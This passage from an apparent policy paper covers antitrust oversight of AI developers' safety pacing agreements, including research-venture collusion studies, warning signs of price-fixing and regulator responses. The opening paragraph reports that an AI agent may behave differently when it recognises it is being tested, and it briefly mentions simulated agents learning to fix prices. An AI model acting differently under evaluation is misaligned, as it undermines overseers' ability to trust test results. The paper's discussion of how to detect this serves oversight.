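An agent may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 perhaps did. Test results also go out of date when companies change their agents. Idowu and colleagues point out the same problem with penalties, since it is hard to decide whether old ones still apply when a developer slightly modifies an agent and presents it as new. Members should have to repeat the paired test whenever they change the model, its instructions or the tools it can use to act under the agreement.

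A failure in simulation is more informative than a pass. If simulated agents can use a mechanism to fix prices after a few hundred rounds, companies with more time and more at stake could probably do it too.

### Evidence that joint research can spread to prices

An agreement that passes its tests can still change how its members compete. Joint research is the closest legal precedent, because American companies have registered research ventures with the government since 1984 under a statute that shields them from triple damages.

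The economists Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts used these registrations in a 2014 study of whether research partners also collude when selling their products. Members should gain market share if a venture cuts their costs, and lose it to outsiders if they hold back output to raise prices. After correcting for the fact that companies choose which ventures to join, the economists found that large networks of ventures among direct competitors tended to reduce members' shares, which fits collusion. Ventures between companies that did not compete with each other seemed to make those companies more efficient.

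This finding suggests that a regulator should look at all the ties between members together, since each might be harmless alone. AI developers may share a safety forum, an evaluator and several research projects, as well as a pacing agreement.

The market-share test is harder to apply to a pacing agreement because members who do slow down may also lose customers to outsiders. Suppose the three-firm market has a fourth firm outside the agreement that can make only 10 units.

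| | Members' share of sales | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | 87% | 42.5 |
| Members adopt the safety measure | 86% | 50 |
| They also cut output to the cartel level | 80% | 70 |

Members lose market share under both agreements, so the price check described earlier is a better way to tell them apart. The cartel raises the price by 27.5, while the safety measure raises the unit cost by only 10.

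Michelle Goeree and Eric Helland tested whether companies also use research joint ventures to collude. In 1993 the Justice Department strengthened its leniency policy, which spares the first company to confess to a cartel from criminal prosecution. This made collusion riskier but did not change the scientific value of joint research. If companies formed ventures only for research, the new policy should not have affected their decisions to join. Goeree and Helland found that companies in telecommunications and in computers and semiconductors became roughly a third less likely to join.

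This evidence is indirect because it concerns which firms joined ventures, not what they charged. Other changes in the 1990s, such as telecommunications reform, may also have affected those decisions. But Congress widened the research statute in 1993 to cover joint production, which should have made ventures more attractive. Together, the two studies give a regulator good reason to watch prices after rivals start cooperating on safety, though neither covered a safety agreement.

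### Warning signs and false alarms

A regulator should collect at least a year of data on prices, discounts, market shares and attempts at entry before a pacing agreement starts, so that it has the basis for comparison that the European Commission lacked when it reviewed shipping consortia. It should keep collecting the data afterwards, without publishing it or passing it to the safety evaluator.

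Authorities already screen other markets for collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe electricity regulators that look for unusually uniform prices and for generators that hold back capacity together. In public procurement, programs trained on known cartels can pick out suspicious bids. Frontier AI has only a few developers and no proven cartel to train such programs on, so a regulator would have to rely on simpler signs and more judgement.

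One such sign is unusually steady prices. When a conspiracy to rig bids for frozen perch sold to the US military collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices, a measure of how much they varied, more than tripled. The 2006 paper that reported this also looked for similarly steady prices at petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, and found no suspicious group of stations.

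| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members' market shares barely change | Customers find it costly to switch | Whether members still bid for each other's customers |
| Members launch similar products at the same time | Each is rushing to answer its rivals, or all were waiting for the same danger test | When each company set its launch date, and why |
| Fewer newcomers enter | Investors have lost interest, or training costs have risen | Whether companies that gave up blame the agreement's tests or thresholds |
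| Prices rise without safety gains | Chips or electricity cost more, or the safety gain is hard to see | Members' costs, and prices charged by companies outside the agreement |
| Discounts become smaller and more alike | Buyers have become better at comparing offers | Individual contracts, in confidence |
| Safety accusations follow price cuts | A company may have cut its safety spending to lower its price | How many accusations the independent judge upheld |

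"Prices rise without safety gains" is the sign most closely tied to the agreement's purpose, but both parts are hard to measure. The price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall quickly, so even a steady price may be suspicious. A safety gain may be invisible if it consists of accidents that didn't happen. The regulator should instead measure what the agreement promised, such as repaired safeguards and spending on safety research.

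The last sign is specific to agreements of this kind, because an ordinary cartel has no safety penalties to misuse.

Even a fairly reliable sign gives many false alarms if price-fixing is rare. Suppose 5% of agreements hide a price cartel, and a sign appears in 80% of those and in 20% of honest agreements. An agreement that shows the sign has only a 17% chance of hiding a cartel. With two independent signs the chance is 46%, and with three it is 77%. Real signs are seldom independent. A shortage of chips, for example, could raise prices, delay launches and discourage newcomers at once. Three signs with one likely cause may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one sign.

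### Responses, from audit to termination

A single sign of collusion should lead to a private request for an explanation, because a public accusation could harm an honest company and might reveal something about its plans to rivals. If the explanation is poor or several unrelated signs appear, the regulator should order an audit of contracts, messages and the mechanism's own records. The safety evaluator should not carry out this audit, because it would have to see the market data it is supposed to avoid.

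If the audit finds that members fixed prices or misused a safety penalty, the regulator should stop that conduct, require damages that grow with the overcharge, and return any deposits that members seized through false charges. It should also look for the part of the mechanism that helped them, fix it, and repeat the paired test.

Suspending a company can reduce competition. In the enforced-rules experiment, suspension cut a firm's production to zero, which left its only rival with the whole market. A regulator could instead exclude the company from members' meetings while it continues to serve customers and obey the safety terms.

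Ending the whole agreement could do more harm than the price-fixing does. Suppose the regulator in the three-firm market discovered that members had added a cartel to the safety term. Ending both would lower total welfare by 900, while ending only the cartel would raise it by 534. Members may realise this and expect the regulator to tolerate their price-fixing for the sake of safety.

A regulator can credibly threaten to end an agreement only if the safety rules would stay in force afterwards. Before approving an agreement, the government should prepare a temporary legal order with the same cap, tests and penalties. If members misuse the agreement, the regulator can withdraw their antitrust protection and bring the order into force the same day. The companies would still have to follow the safety rules but would have no reason to meet. This approach probably requires new legislation, and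 it is much harder between states, where no authority can impose such an order.
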